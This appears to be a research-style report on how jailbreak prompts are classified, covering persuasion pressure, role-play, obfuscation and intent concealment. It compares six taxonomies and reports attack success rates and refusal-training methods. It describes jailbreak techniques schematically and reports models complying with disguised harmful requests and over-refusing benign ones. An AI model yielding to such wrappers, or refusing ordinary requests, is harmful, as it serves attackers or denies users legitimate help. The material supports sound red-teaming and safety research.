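# Classifying harmful requests by the pressure and disguise they apply

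## Harmful requests, their disguises and how models refuse them

A large language model is a computer program that writes replies to the text a user types, called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, weapons or exposing somebody's private data. People who want that help anyway often plead, invent a story, respell words that would reveal the request's purpose, or give an innocent reason for asking. The model then sometimes answers a question it would have refused if asked plainly.

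The *harmful request* is the thing the model should refuse, apart from anything added to it. The *wrapper* is the text or transformation that the user adds to make the model comply. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Wrappers can be worded in endless ways, but they have describable properties, or *features*, such as an appeal to authority or an assigned persona. Features make it possible to compare wrappers that share no words.

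### Four groups of features

The table shows what four broad groups of features do to one harmful request, written here as [request].

| Feature | What the user changes | Schematic form |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | [request] |
| Persuasion pressure | Adds reasons, emotion, authority, urgency or insistence | [grounds for complying] + [request] |
| Role-play framing | Sets up a persona, story or scenario within which the model is to answer | [persona or scene] + [request, as part of the scene] |
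| Obfuscation | Alters the surface of the text: spelling, encoding, language, splitting | [request, in altered characters or in pieces] |
| Intent concealment | Leaves the text readable but hides or misstates the purpose | [request, reworded around a harmless purpose] |

A labeller has to distinguish obfuscation, which hides the request itself, from intent concealment, which hides the purpose behind it. Decoding an obfuscated prompt reveals the harmful request. A prompt with concealed intent is already legible, but its purpose is missing or false. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full the one that read like an engineering exercise, and refused the other, which stated the aim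 a little more openly. Concealed intent is hard to label because someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a fireworks technician, could have written the first prompt word for word.

Real prompts also mix features. A false claim to be doing research both gives the model a reason to comply and misstates the purpose of the request. A user can also adopt a persona and write a plea in code.

### The harm sought and the technique used

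*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classifies jailbreaks along two independent axes, the attacker's technique and the harm the attacker wants. It allows several technique labels on one prompt, so prompts that combine techniques don't need a separate category. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between "attacks" and "hazards", and calls the two dimensions "complementary and orthogonal".

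Rao and colleagues use "intent" for the harm axis, but here the *harm category* is the topic of the harm, such as fraud, weapons or privacy. A *technique label* is an annotation of the wrapper's features. An *intent label* is an annotation of what the user is trying to achieve, ignoring the wrapper. For a prompt that asks a fictional banker to recite a deceptive letter, the harm category is fraud, the technique label is role-play framing, and the intent label would be something like "obtain a usable letter for deceiving bank customers".

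A set of prompts can be evenly spread on one axis and very uneven on the other. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) wrote five questions for each of eight scenarios prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy. They paired each of the 40 questions with each of 78 jailbreak templates from a public website, for a total of 3,120 combinations. They sorted the templates into three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation, for example to a game or an experiment. "Privilege escalation" tries to switch the restrictions off directly, and "attention shifting" turns the question into another task, such as translation. The following counts are calculated from their percentages and cover three of the eight scenarios.

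| Technique | Illegal activities | Fraud or deception | Privacy violation | All eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 380 | 380 | 380 | 3,040 |
| Privilege escalation | 70 | 70 | 70 | 560 |
| Attention shifting | 25 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| All combinations | 390 | 390 | 390 | 3,120 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one template can belong to several types. The prompts are spread evenly across topics, but almost all of them use pretending, and the 200 attention-shifting prompts come from only five templates. The average success rate over this set is therefore close to the success rate for pretending, whatever the topic.

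A set of harmful requests has to include examples of each combination of topic and technique, even if the totals for each topic and each technique are already balanced. If every privacy request came as role-play and every weapons request came in code, nobody could tell whether the topic or the technique caused a failure.

### How developers train a model to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it most of its abilities but doesn't teach it to reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers add that behavior afterwards, usually with some combination of three methods.

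The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is to fine-tune it on examples. Developers collect prompts with example answers, add harmful prompts whose answer is a refusal, and train the model to imitate the answers. For a prompt x and a target answer with words y₁ … yₙ, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which raises the probability of each correct next word. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Too many refusal examples cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of a benign request because it looks harmful, according to the survey of these methods in *RISA* (2026).

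The examples need not all teach the same refusal. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) chose a type of response for each prompt based on its safety category and on small classifiers that checked for, among other things, a risk of self-harm or embedded adversarial instructions. Depending on the result, the target answer offered a helpline, refused with a short explanation, or responded to the benign part of the prompt and ignored the rest.

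Preference learning uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In the pairs described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the preferred answer to a harmful prompt was safe and the rejected one unsafe. For a safe prompt, the preferred answer was an ordinary safe reply and the rejected one a needless refusal, so the same data discouraged both errors. The developers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

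In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers of Nemotron 3 Super used this method to reduce over-refusal and, separately, to make the model resist jailbreaks. To find hard cases for the jailbreak training, they attacked an early version of the model with an automated rewriting procedure and kept the prompts that often succeeded. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a similar sequence, with fine-tuning on answers that reason about the refusal policy followed by reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful prompts.

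Older refusal training rewarded models for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, which depends on reading the user's intent from the prompt. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes the training brittle when users conceal their intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead graded the answer, using the reward r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the change improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

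Further training can make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests the openly released Olmo 3 models at successive training stages. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch trained to follow instructions, fine-tuning reduced this rate to 3.0%. Preference learning then raised it, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.9%. Because the stages used different data and had different aims, these figures do not show that preference learning is inherently unsafe.

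Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Guard models, judges and the attack success rate

Many deployed systems use a *guard model* instead of relying on the model's own refusals. A guard model is a separate classifier that marks prompts or answers as safe or harmful, and the operator can block whatever it flags. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one openly released family, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also names a harm category. Operators can choose whether to treat controversial text as safe or unsafe. The categories include "jailbreak", which applies only to prompts. Because jailbreaking is a technique rather than a type of harm, a system that reports one category per prompt can report the technique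 or the harm, but not both. Guard models can also grade answers in reinforcement learning, in which case their mistakes become part of the next model's training.

To test a model, researchers send it wrapped requests and pass the answers to a *judge*, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce an answer the judge marks as harmful. If 200 wrapped requests produce 30 such answers, the rate is 15%.

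That number means little without the rate for the same requests undisguised. Maple and colleagues sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then altered by known attacks. The plain requests drew unsafe answers 11.08% of the time and the altered ones 18.65%, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points.

Their judge checks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and then gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for practical help in carrying it out. In most harm categories, a 2 on either score counts as a violation. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second figure cannot hold across the whole benchmark, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers could never report an unsafe rate below 37.9%. The answers used to check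 the judge were presumably harder to judge than average. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute rates as precise.

Judges also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a classifier that detects refusals and treated refusal accuracy as one minus the attack success rate. Any answer that does not refuse therefore counts as a successful attack, even if it is vague and useless. The paper's results also show why a test set needs benign prompts. One comparison model, K2-V2, scored 99.6% on harmful prompts and 5.7% on benign ones, as a model that refuses nearly everything would.

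### Two proposed causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why wrappers work. It proposes two causes and tests them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models that spring.

They called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A wrapper around a harmful request can set these aims against each other, so that refusing means disobeying an otherwise harmless instruction. With one wrapper that restricted how the model could phrase its answer, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to a quarter of 32 harmful prompts. It gave none when the rules were reversed, so the effect came from the content of the instructions rather than their mere presence.

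The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often process inputs that it was never trained to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put the prompts into a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave on-topic answers to 34% of the prompts, so the more capable model was more exposed. They concluded that scale alone would not fix either cause.

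Obfuscation fits most naturally under mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues attributed popular role-play wrappers to competing objectives, because these wrappers work through dense instructions about how to play a character. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also attributes claims of an educational or research purpose, which are one form of intent concealment, to competing objectives. Persuasion pressure fits there too, though that is an inference from the theory. Concealed intent could equally count as mismatched generalisation if the safety training consisted mainly of openly malicious prompts. This flexibility is a weakness, because a theory that can place a feature under either cause predicts little about it. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training and could confirm their account only indirectly, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of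 Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis".

In their test, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play prompts. Yet for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one other attack worked. This bears directly on the use of labels, because training against a named technique had stopped that technique, with some over-refusal, but had left the model vulnerable to others.

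Anyone who builds a prompt set therefore has to settle which features predict that a model will fail, and whether labelling those features improves training. The features may show an *interaction*, where one feature's effect depends on which others are present. A persona or a plea, for example, may have little effect alone but a large effect in combination. An *undifferentiated set*, whose prompts are labelled only as harmful or safe, takes less work to make. Adding technique and intent labels is worth the extra work only if the resulting model refuses more wrapped requests, including kinds of wrapper that the training set did not contain, without refusing more harmless ones.

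## Choosing a classification scheme

A classification scheme determines what a labeller can record about a wrapper, and therefore what can be counted later. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 44 schemes for jailbreaks and for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that overrides the instructions an application or its user has given a model. They extracted 1,488 categories, of which 779 concerned how the attacker had built the text. The other 709 covered matters such as the attacker's goal, the channel that carried the text to the model, or the method used to find the text. A tester cannot use a scheme made only of these other categories to learn which wrappers work on a model, however detailed the scheme is.

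### Six schemes compared

The schemes of Liu and colleagues and of Rao and colleagues date from 2023. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), from Sapienza University of Rome, draws a scheme from earlier literature and refines it on conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, released version 0.7 of its jailbreak methodology in February 2026. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the taxonomy for that methodology. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight families to index the memory of a guard model.

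| Scheme | What gets a label | Levels | Main groups | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A jailbreak template | 2 | Pretending, attention shifting, privilege escalation (10 patterns) | Several |
| Rao and colleagues | A prompt | 2 | Linguistic levels, from spelling up to context | Several |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | A whole conversation | 3 | Impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict, data poisoning | Several |
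| Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | A single prompt | 3 | Perturbation, encoding abuse, overt carriers, composition and ordering (8 categories, 17 leaves) | One |
| Choi and colleagues | A record in the guard's memory | 1 | Direct request, persuasion, role injection, payload splitting, content transformation, multi-turn priming, benign wrapper conflict, obfuscation; also "other" | One |
| Damianakis and Psounis | A stretch of text within a prompt | 3 | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation, social engineering, scenario framing, output coercion (34 techniques, 131 sub-techniques) | Usually one per stretch, several per prompt |

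Some of these names are misleading. "Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues use it for steering a conversation with false premises, bad examples or small, escalating steps. An "overt carrier" is openly worded text, such as a role-play story or an order to ignore the rules. "Structural spoofing" means formatting a message so it appears to come from a trusted source.

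The unit being labelled matters as much as the list of categories. If a labeller marks a three-message conversation "role play" and "persuasion", readers can't tell whether the user combined the two or switched from one to the other when the first failed. If the labeller marks a template instead, any doubt about that label extends to the labels of all 40 prompts that Liu and colleagues made from the template.

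The groups also fit the features in this reference unevenly. Only three of the six schemes have a top-level group for persuasion pressure: those of Giarrusso and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis, who call it social engineering. None has a top-level group for concealed intent, which falls under fictional scenarios, persuasion or composition, depending on the scheme.

### The MLCommons design rules

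When testers group attacks informally, a model can seem to have become safer only because the mix of attacks has changed. Maple and colleagues wrote the rules of version 0.7 with this mistake in mind. Fixed categories, with rules for placing each attack, let testers see the mix and compare it from one test to the next.

The taxonomy has to meet six requirements. It covers only what a user can do with one prompt, so that testers can trace a failure to the prompt and not to poisoned training data or a badly configured application. It groups attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt acts on the model. Grouping by outcome, such as "policy evasion", would mix encoded requests with reworded ones, and testers couldn't tell which defence had failed. Each prompt belongs in exactly one *leaf*, a category with no subdivisions. Each branch divides by a single stated criterion. Every category needs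 prompts that testers can run, and together the categories have to cover the main ways of getting past a refusal.

By their own scoring, their framework met all six of these requirements, and none of the eight earlier frameworks they compared met more than three. They also chose the requirements, so the result mostly shows that the other frameworks had different purposes.

The perturbation family illustrates the splitting rules. It holds prompts that change the wording of a request but keep its meaning. *Plain* perturbations are made by hand for one prompt and are divided into changes to characters and changes to words or phrases. *Transfer* perturbations are made for reuse on many prompts, usually with automated rewriting.

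This split between plain and transfer perturbations conflicts with version 0.7's requirement that membership depend only on what is observable in the prompt, because a labeller who sees a paraphrased request can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Labellers can reproduce the label only if whoever made the prompt recorded how they made it. Damianakis and Psounis avoid the problem by leaving the search method out of their taxonomy and classifying the resulting text.

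Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge, sorted attacks from sources dated 2015 to 2025 into it, and revised it until every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf. New techniques can get new leaves without moving the old ones, which keeps results from different years comparable. But this fit does not yet show that independent labellers would choose the same leaves, because the designers adjusted the tree to achieve it.

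Because any technique can take countless forms, version 0.7 also sorts attacks into tiers. Tier 1 contains the representative mechanisms that the benchmark is meant to report results on. Tiers 2 and 3 give researchers wider coverage without making the benchmark unmanageable.

MLCommons (2026) presented version 0.7 as groundwork and "not a Benchmark release". The benchmark, version 1.0, followed in October 2026 with the same taxonomy. Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks for that version, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Each attack occupies one leaf, so at least five of the 17 leaves had no attack.

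The one-leaf rule lets version 1.0 report a separate rate of unsafe answers for each category. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation. Maple and colleagues reported no result for "content framing and deception" because they excluded that category's attack due to a limitation of the automated judge.

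### What the rules leave out

Version 0.7 excludes attacks that unfold over several turns. These attacks depend on what the model has already said and how the attacker adapts, so individual prompts are hard to label. Tests are also hard to repeat under controlled conditions, because two testers who start with the same message could soon be having different conversations.

It also excludes attacks dominated by social engineering, by which Maple and colleagues mean attacks that work mainly by deceiving people, such as phishing, rather than by changing how a model interprets a prompt. A user who pleads with the model in a single message is still within scope. But none of the four families or eight categories is named for persuasion, so a labeller has to file the plea under something else, and readers cannot work out a rate for pressure from the results.

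The loss of multi-turn attacks is more serious for anyone studying pressure, because people apply much of it over time. They insist after a refusal, build trust, remind the other person of an earlier concession, or ask for a little more each time. In a single prompt, a user can repeat an instruction or invent an earlier concession, but can't respond to an actual refusal.

The Sapienza conversations contained an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. In 36 of them, the students used only gradual escalation, and 12 of those attempts succeeded. A single-turn benchmark would have recorded none of these successes. A model can therefore score well on the MLCommons benchmark and still comply with harmful requests from a persistent user.

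Version 0.7 also leaves out multilingual attacks, even though its coverage requirement mentions translation. Anyone testing obfuscation has to add prompts in other languages.

### One label or several

When each prompt has one label, the category totals add up to the size of the set, and a tester can draw the same number of prompts from every category. Two laboratories that follow the same placement rules can also compare their figures directly.

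Counts are harder to interpret when a conversation can have several labels. In the Sapienza data, 185 conversations ended in a successful attack, but the successes listed for the seven families sum to 311. A successful conversation that used both role play and persuasion counts as a success for each, even if one of them contributed nothing. A family's success rate is therefore the rate for conversations in which it appeared, which can differ greatly from the family's own effect.

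A single label is also easy to assign when a benchmark creates its own prompts. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, each prompt takes the label of the attack used to make it, so nobody has to read the prompt to classify it.

Prompts collected from users or competitions may combine techniques, because their writers were not trying to keep them apart. Version 0.7 excludes any prompt that combines techniques unless one clearly dominates. This keeps the labels clean, but it may remove the prompts that skilled attackers prefer.

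Damianakis and Psounis provide data for a rough estimate of how much a single label would lose. They labelled 4,663 attack templates, mostly from benchmarks, and 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by live defences. Their class "instruction manipulation" includes plain commands and appeared in 99% of both groups, so it does little to distinguish one wrapper from another. Adding up the shares of the other five classes gives an average of 0.9 classes per benchmark template and 2.3 per competition template. A single label would therefore capture most of the distinguishing information for the benchmark templates but less than half for the competition ones. These were prompt injections, and the proportions for jailbreaks may differ.

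Detecting an interaction between techniques also requires allowing several labels for each conversation. The most effective pair in the Sapienza data combined a prescribed opening for the answer with a legitimate goal placed beside the harmful one, and it succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But the success rate among all combined attacks that used a prescribed opening was 31.1%, so adding the legitimate goal brought no visible gain.

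The drawback is that most combinations of labels have little data. The 4,663 templates carried 631 different sets of class and technique labels, an average of about seven templates per set. Few combinations occur often enough to support a reliable success rate, so a team that wants to study interactions usually has to write prompts for the combinations it cares about.

A common worry is that labellers will disagree more when they can choose several labels. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 300 templates and compared its labels with those of the first author, who worked without seeing the model's choices. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, measured by micro-F1, which penalises both missing and extra labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. These scores are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they look because one class is nearly always present,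 which raises the class score, and the human labeller was a designer of the scheme.

Their rules also suggest a way to keep the advantages of both approaches. A labeller takes one stretch of text at a time and identifies what it changes, such as the apparent source of the instruction, the reason to comply, or the situation in which the model is to answer. Each stretch gets one class, except that obfuscation can be combined with another class because it rewrites the words themselves. A claim of authority counts as social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose and as structural spoofing if it is made through fake system formatting. The labeller then gives the whole prompt every class assigned to its parts.

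*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) takes a simpler middle course by giving each attack two labels, one for how it searches for a working prompt and one for how it packages the harmful intent. The categories within each label can stay exclusive because the two labels describe different aspects of the attack. However, an attack that combines two packaging techniques would still be labeled with only one of them.

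For a new prompt set, the safest choice is to store several labels per prompt and use a written priority rule to pick one whenever a report needs totals, because the other labels can't be recovered from a set that stores only one.

### An academic pretext in six schemes

Suppose a user claims to be a doctoral student who needs [request] for a thesis. If the claim is false, the prompt combines persuasion pressure with intent concealment. The six schemes would classify it as follows.

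| Scheme | Category for the academic pretext | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pretending: research experiment | Nearest pattern |
| Rao and colleagues | Cognitive hacking | Giarrusso and colleagues match their impersonation family to it |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fictional scenarios: benign context framing | Stated in the definition |
| Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | Composition and ordering: content framing and deception | Inferred from the description of the family |
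| Choi and colleagues | Persuasion | Stated in the definition |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Social engineering: pretext | Follows from the rule for real-world purposes |

The schemes disagree because each attributes the attack's effect to a different feature of the request. Giarrusso and colleagues focus on the setting, so they group an academic study with role play and fiction as scenarios in which the request appears less risky. Choi and colleagues focus on the justification, and consider a polite, well-reasoned frame to be the attack itself when the underlying request remains harmful.

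Damianakis and Psounis distinguish social engineering from scenario framing by whether a request invokes the real world or a fictional one. They treat a real-world purpose as a reason to comply and a fictional world as a changed situation. The doctoral student example therefore counts as social engineering, but a story about a doctoral student counts as scenario framing. Choi and colleagues might not make the same distinction, since their examples of persuasion include the pretext of doing research for fiction.

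The thesis claim's place in version 0.7 is less certain. It fits the composition family well, because that family includes harmless context followed by a harmful core. A labeller could also argue for overt carriers, because the claim is openly worded and nothing needs reordering. If content framing is the right category, the current MLCommons results contain no figure for academic pretexts, since version 1.0 excluded the only attack of that kind.

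Small additions to the prompt can change its labels. If the user adds that a supervisor has approved the work, a labeller using Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme would probably add the persuasion label, because that family includes appeals to authority. The conversation would then count towards both families.

### How the category changes a persuasion success rate

The choice of classification scheme can change a published result, as the Sapienza figures show. Persuasion appeared in 250 conversations, of which 36 succeeded (14.4%). Another 51 conversations used only benign context framing, so that rate excludes them.

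If all 51 used an academic pretext, a labeller following Choi and colleagues would move them to persuasion. At most 11 of them can have succeeded, because the techniques with the most successes when used alone had 12 each. The table shows the two extremes.

| Where the 51 conversations go | Successes among them | Persuasion | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenarios, as published | 0 to 11 | 36 of 250 (14.4%) | 105 of 696 (15.1%) |
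| Persuasion | 0 | 36 of 301 (12.0%) | 105 of 645 (16.3%) |
| Persuasion | 11 | 47 of 301 (15.6%) | 94 of 645 (14.6%) |

The persuasion rate could fall to 12.0% or rise to 15.6% without any change in what the students typed or how the model answered. Nine successes among the 51 would be enough to put persuasion ahead of the other family.

Assuming that all 51 were academic pretexts is generous, because the category also includes games and other low-risk settings. But benign context framing appeared another 240 times alongside other techniques, and moving some of those conversations would shift the rates further. The published gap between the families was only 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

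Two studies may report different persuasion rates only because one counts academic pretexts as persuasion and the other doesn't. A study can prevent this confusion by labeling pretexts separately and reporting persuasion rates with and without them. Readers can then regroup the results to match another scheme.

### Matching the scheme to the task

An auditor mainly needs a result that someone else can reproduce, while someone diagnosing a model needs to know which parts of a prompt occur together when the model fails. For diagnosis, the rules of Damianakis and Psounis suit single prompts best. They designed their scheme for prompt injection, though, so its classes for faked system messages and tool results may go unused in tests of a plain chatbot. Giarrusso and colleagues' categories cover conversations better because they include repeated requests and gradual escalation.

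Training data need categories that labellers can apply quickly and extend when new techniques appear. The eight families of Choi and colleagues suit this well. They include the direct request, which a training set needs for comparison with requests that use pressure or disguise. When nothing fits, the labeller writes a short description under "other", and a description that keeps recurring can become a new family. Each record also has separate fields for the requested action and the intended harm, so the technique label doesn't have to convey either. This recommendation is based on the scheme's structure, not on a comparison of models trained with different labels.

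The older schemes are still useful for comparing new results with studies from 2023, but their categories are too coarse for most new sets. For instance, Liu and colleagues put role play and research experiments under the same main type.

| Task | Scheme to start from | Main reason | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model or comparing releases | Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | Stable categories and totals that add up | Separate tests for persuasion, multi-turn attacks and other languages |
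| Diagnosing failures on single prompts | Damianakis and Psounis | Labels for each part of a prompt | Harm categories, intent labels and enough prompts for each combination of interest |
| Diagnosing failures in conversations | Giarrusso and colleagues | Categories for repetition and escalation | Labels for each turn and a separate label for pretexts |
| Labelling training data | Choi and colleagues | A short list that labellers can extend | Permission to give one prompt several labels |

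## Recognising persuasion pressure

Persuasion pressure pushes a model to comply but can leave the harmful request readable. Labellers can test for it by deleting every sentence that pushes the model to comply and checking whether the same request remains in readable form. If it does, the deleted sentences were persuasion pressure. If something else remains, the prompt also has another feature.

| Prompt | What remains after deletion | Label |
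|---|---|---|
| A claim that an expert approves, then [request] | [request] | Persuasion pressure |
| An easier request, which the model grants, then [request] | [request] | Persuasion pressure |
| [request], repeated several times | One copy of [request] | Persuasion pressure |
| A plea, then [request] in code | Coded text | Persuasion pressure and obfuscation |
| A plea, then [request] reworded around a harmless purpose | A readable request whose real purpose is missing | Persuasion pressure and intent concealment |
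| A scene in which a character needs [request] | The whole scene, because no sentence pushes | Role-play framing |

Pressure can sit in earlier messages, so labellers have to apply the test to the whole conversation.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, automated something close to this test. They trained a summariser to reduce persuasive prompts to their core question, and passed only the summary to GPT-4. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 2%, so GPT-4 could refuse nearly all of these requests once the persuasion was removed. Because the summariser had learned from pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, it could also restore blunt wording that the persuasive version had softened, which deleting sentences can't do. One of the published prompts, for example, asks for a general explanation where the plain request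 asked for instructions. Deleting its emotional sentences would leave the milder question, so a labeller should record the change from instructions to explanation separately.

### Argument, social influence and coercion

Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They give each technique a name, a definition and an example of someone using it to urge another person to quit smoking. They group the techniques into broader strategies, such as appeals to information, credibility, norms, relationships or scarcity. The paper counts 13 strategies, but its table lists 15.

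Forty labels are hard to apply consistently. For instance, "expert endorsement" and "authority endorsement" differ only in whether the user cites a specialist or another trusted source, such as a major newspaper. Some names are also misleading. Zeng and colleagues use "reciprocity" to mean adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking. Most other researchers use it to mean returning a favour, which is closer to what Zeng and colleagues call "favor". Anyone who merges two prompt sets by technique name could therefore combine unrelated prompts.

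Giarrusso and colleagues reduced the list to six groups and added material from other work. For most purposes, a labeller can sort the six groups into three classes.

| Class | What pushes the model | Groups in Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | A reason that the model can assess on its merits | Logic, evidence and numbers |
| Social influence | A cue about who is asking, what others do, or what the model owes the user | Authority and norms; emotion, reciprocity and commitment |
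| Coercion | A cost attached to refusing or delaying, or sheer persistence | Urgency and scarcity; manipulation and threats; repeated instructions |

The distinction between argument and influence follows a long-standing idea in social psychology that people either examine the quality of a message or rely on simple cues. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies* (Chen and Yang, 2021) uses this idea to sort eight strategies found in online requests for loans and free pizza. It classifies evidence, impact and credibility as appeals to quality, and commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity as cues. The table above instead groups authority with the cues, because a chatbot can rarely check a credential and an expert's approval does not make a harmful request less harmful.

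Even trained labellers disagree about such categories. When Chen and Yang's four research assistants labelled the same 400 sentences, their agreement was between 0.54 and 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Coercion is the least settled class. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, use a definition of persuasion that requires the recipient to remain free to decline, which excludes coercion. This report counts coercion as persuasion pressure because a threat, like a compliment, passes the deletion test. Damianakis and Psounis put urgency and threats in one type, but they treat repetition as a way of manipulating instructions. They also match gradual escalation to "foot-in-the-door", the commitment technique of starting with a small request. Giarrusso and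 colleagues classify escalation as data poisoning, so their persuasion figures exclude it.

### Legitimate reasons and manipulation

People use most of these techniques honestly every day. A nurse who tells a model that a patient is deteriorating and urgently asks for the maximum dose of a drug is using evidence and time pressure for a good purpose.

Much of Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 persuasion techniques is ordinary communication, as a recoding from October 2026 shows. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) classified 31 of the techniques as "aligned", including logical appeals, compliments, supply scarcity and time pressure. They split one of the other nine, "exploiting weakness", into three, which made 11. Seven of these are "coercive", such as threats and social punishment, and four are "distortive", such as false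 promises and misrepresentation.

This scheme was designed for models that persuade others, not for users who pressure a model. In the main experiment, a model playing a prosecutor tried to convince a second model, playing a juror, that a defendant was guilty. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a shift towards conviction, but logical appeal and anchoring, which sets a first figure or fact as a reference point, were also positively associated with it. Believing someone is guilty is different from agreeing to a harmful request, but the result suggests that honest and dishonest techniques can both influence a language model.

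The recoding is hard to apply to jailbreaks because the same sentence can be aligned or distortive depending on whether it is true. Zeng and colleagues asked for invented references wherever a technique needed data or an authority in the prompts they first used to train their rewriting model. Such a prompt is evidence-based persuasion in form but false information in content. Labellers should therefore record the class of pressure in one field and the truth of the claims in another, with "unknown" as an option for truth. Testers who write their own prompts know which claims are false, but labellers of prompts collected from users usually don't. A model trained to treat every stated reason as a warning sign would also refuse legitimate requests, such as the nurse's.

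Some researchers use "persuasion" even more broadly. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) includes role-playing, fictional scenarios and educational purposes among its "persuasive strategies", alongside flattery and pressure. A persuasion success rate under that definition also covers role-play framing and intent concealment.

### Early success rates

Zeng and colleagues first tested their techniques on GPT-3.5, with three harmful requests for each of 14 policy categories. A fine-tuned model rewrote every request 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 prompts. A prompt counted as a success only if a GPT-4 judge scored the answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests. But logical appeal and authority endorsement succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats were generally less successful.

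The best technique also depended on the topic. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal practice and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, comes from a second test with 50 requests. Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each request and counted a success if any attempt worked. If the 400 attempts were independent, each would need only a 0.63% chance of success to give a 92% chance of at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.0063)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92. The figure therefore measures what a very persistent attacker could achieve, not how often a single persuasive prompt works. The models also date from 2023, and even then the method never succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds.

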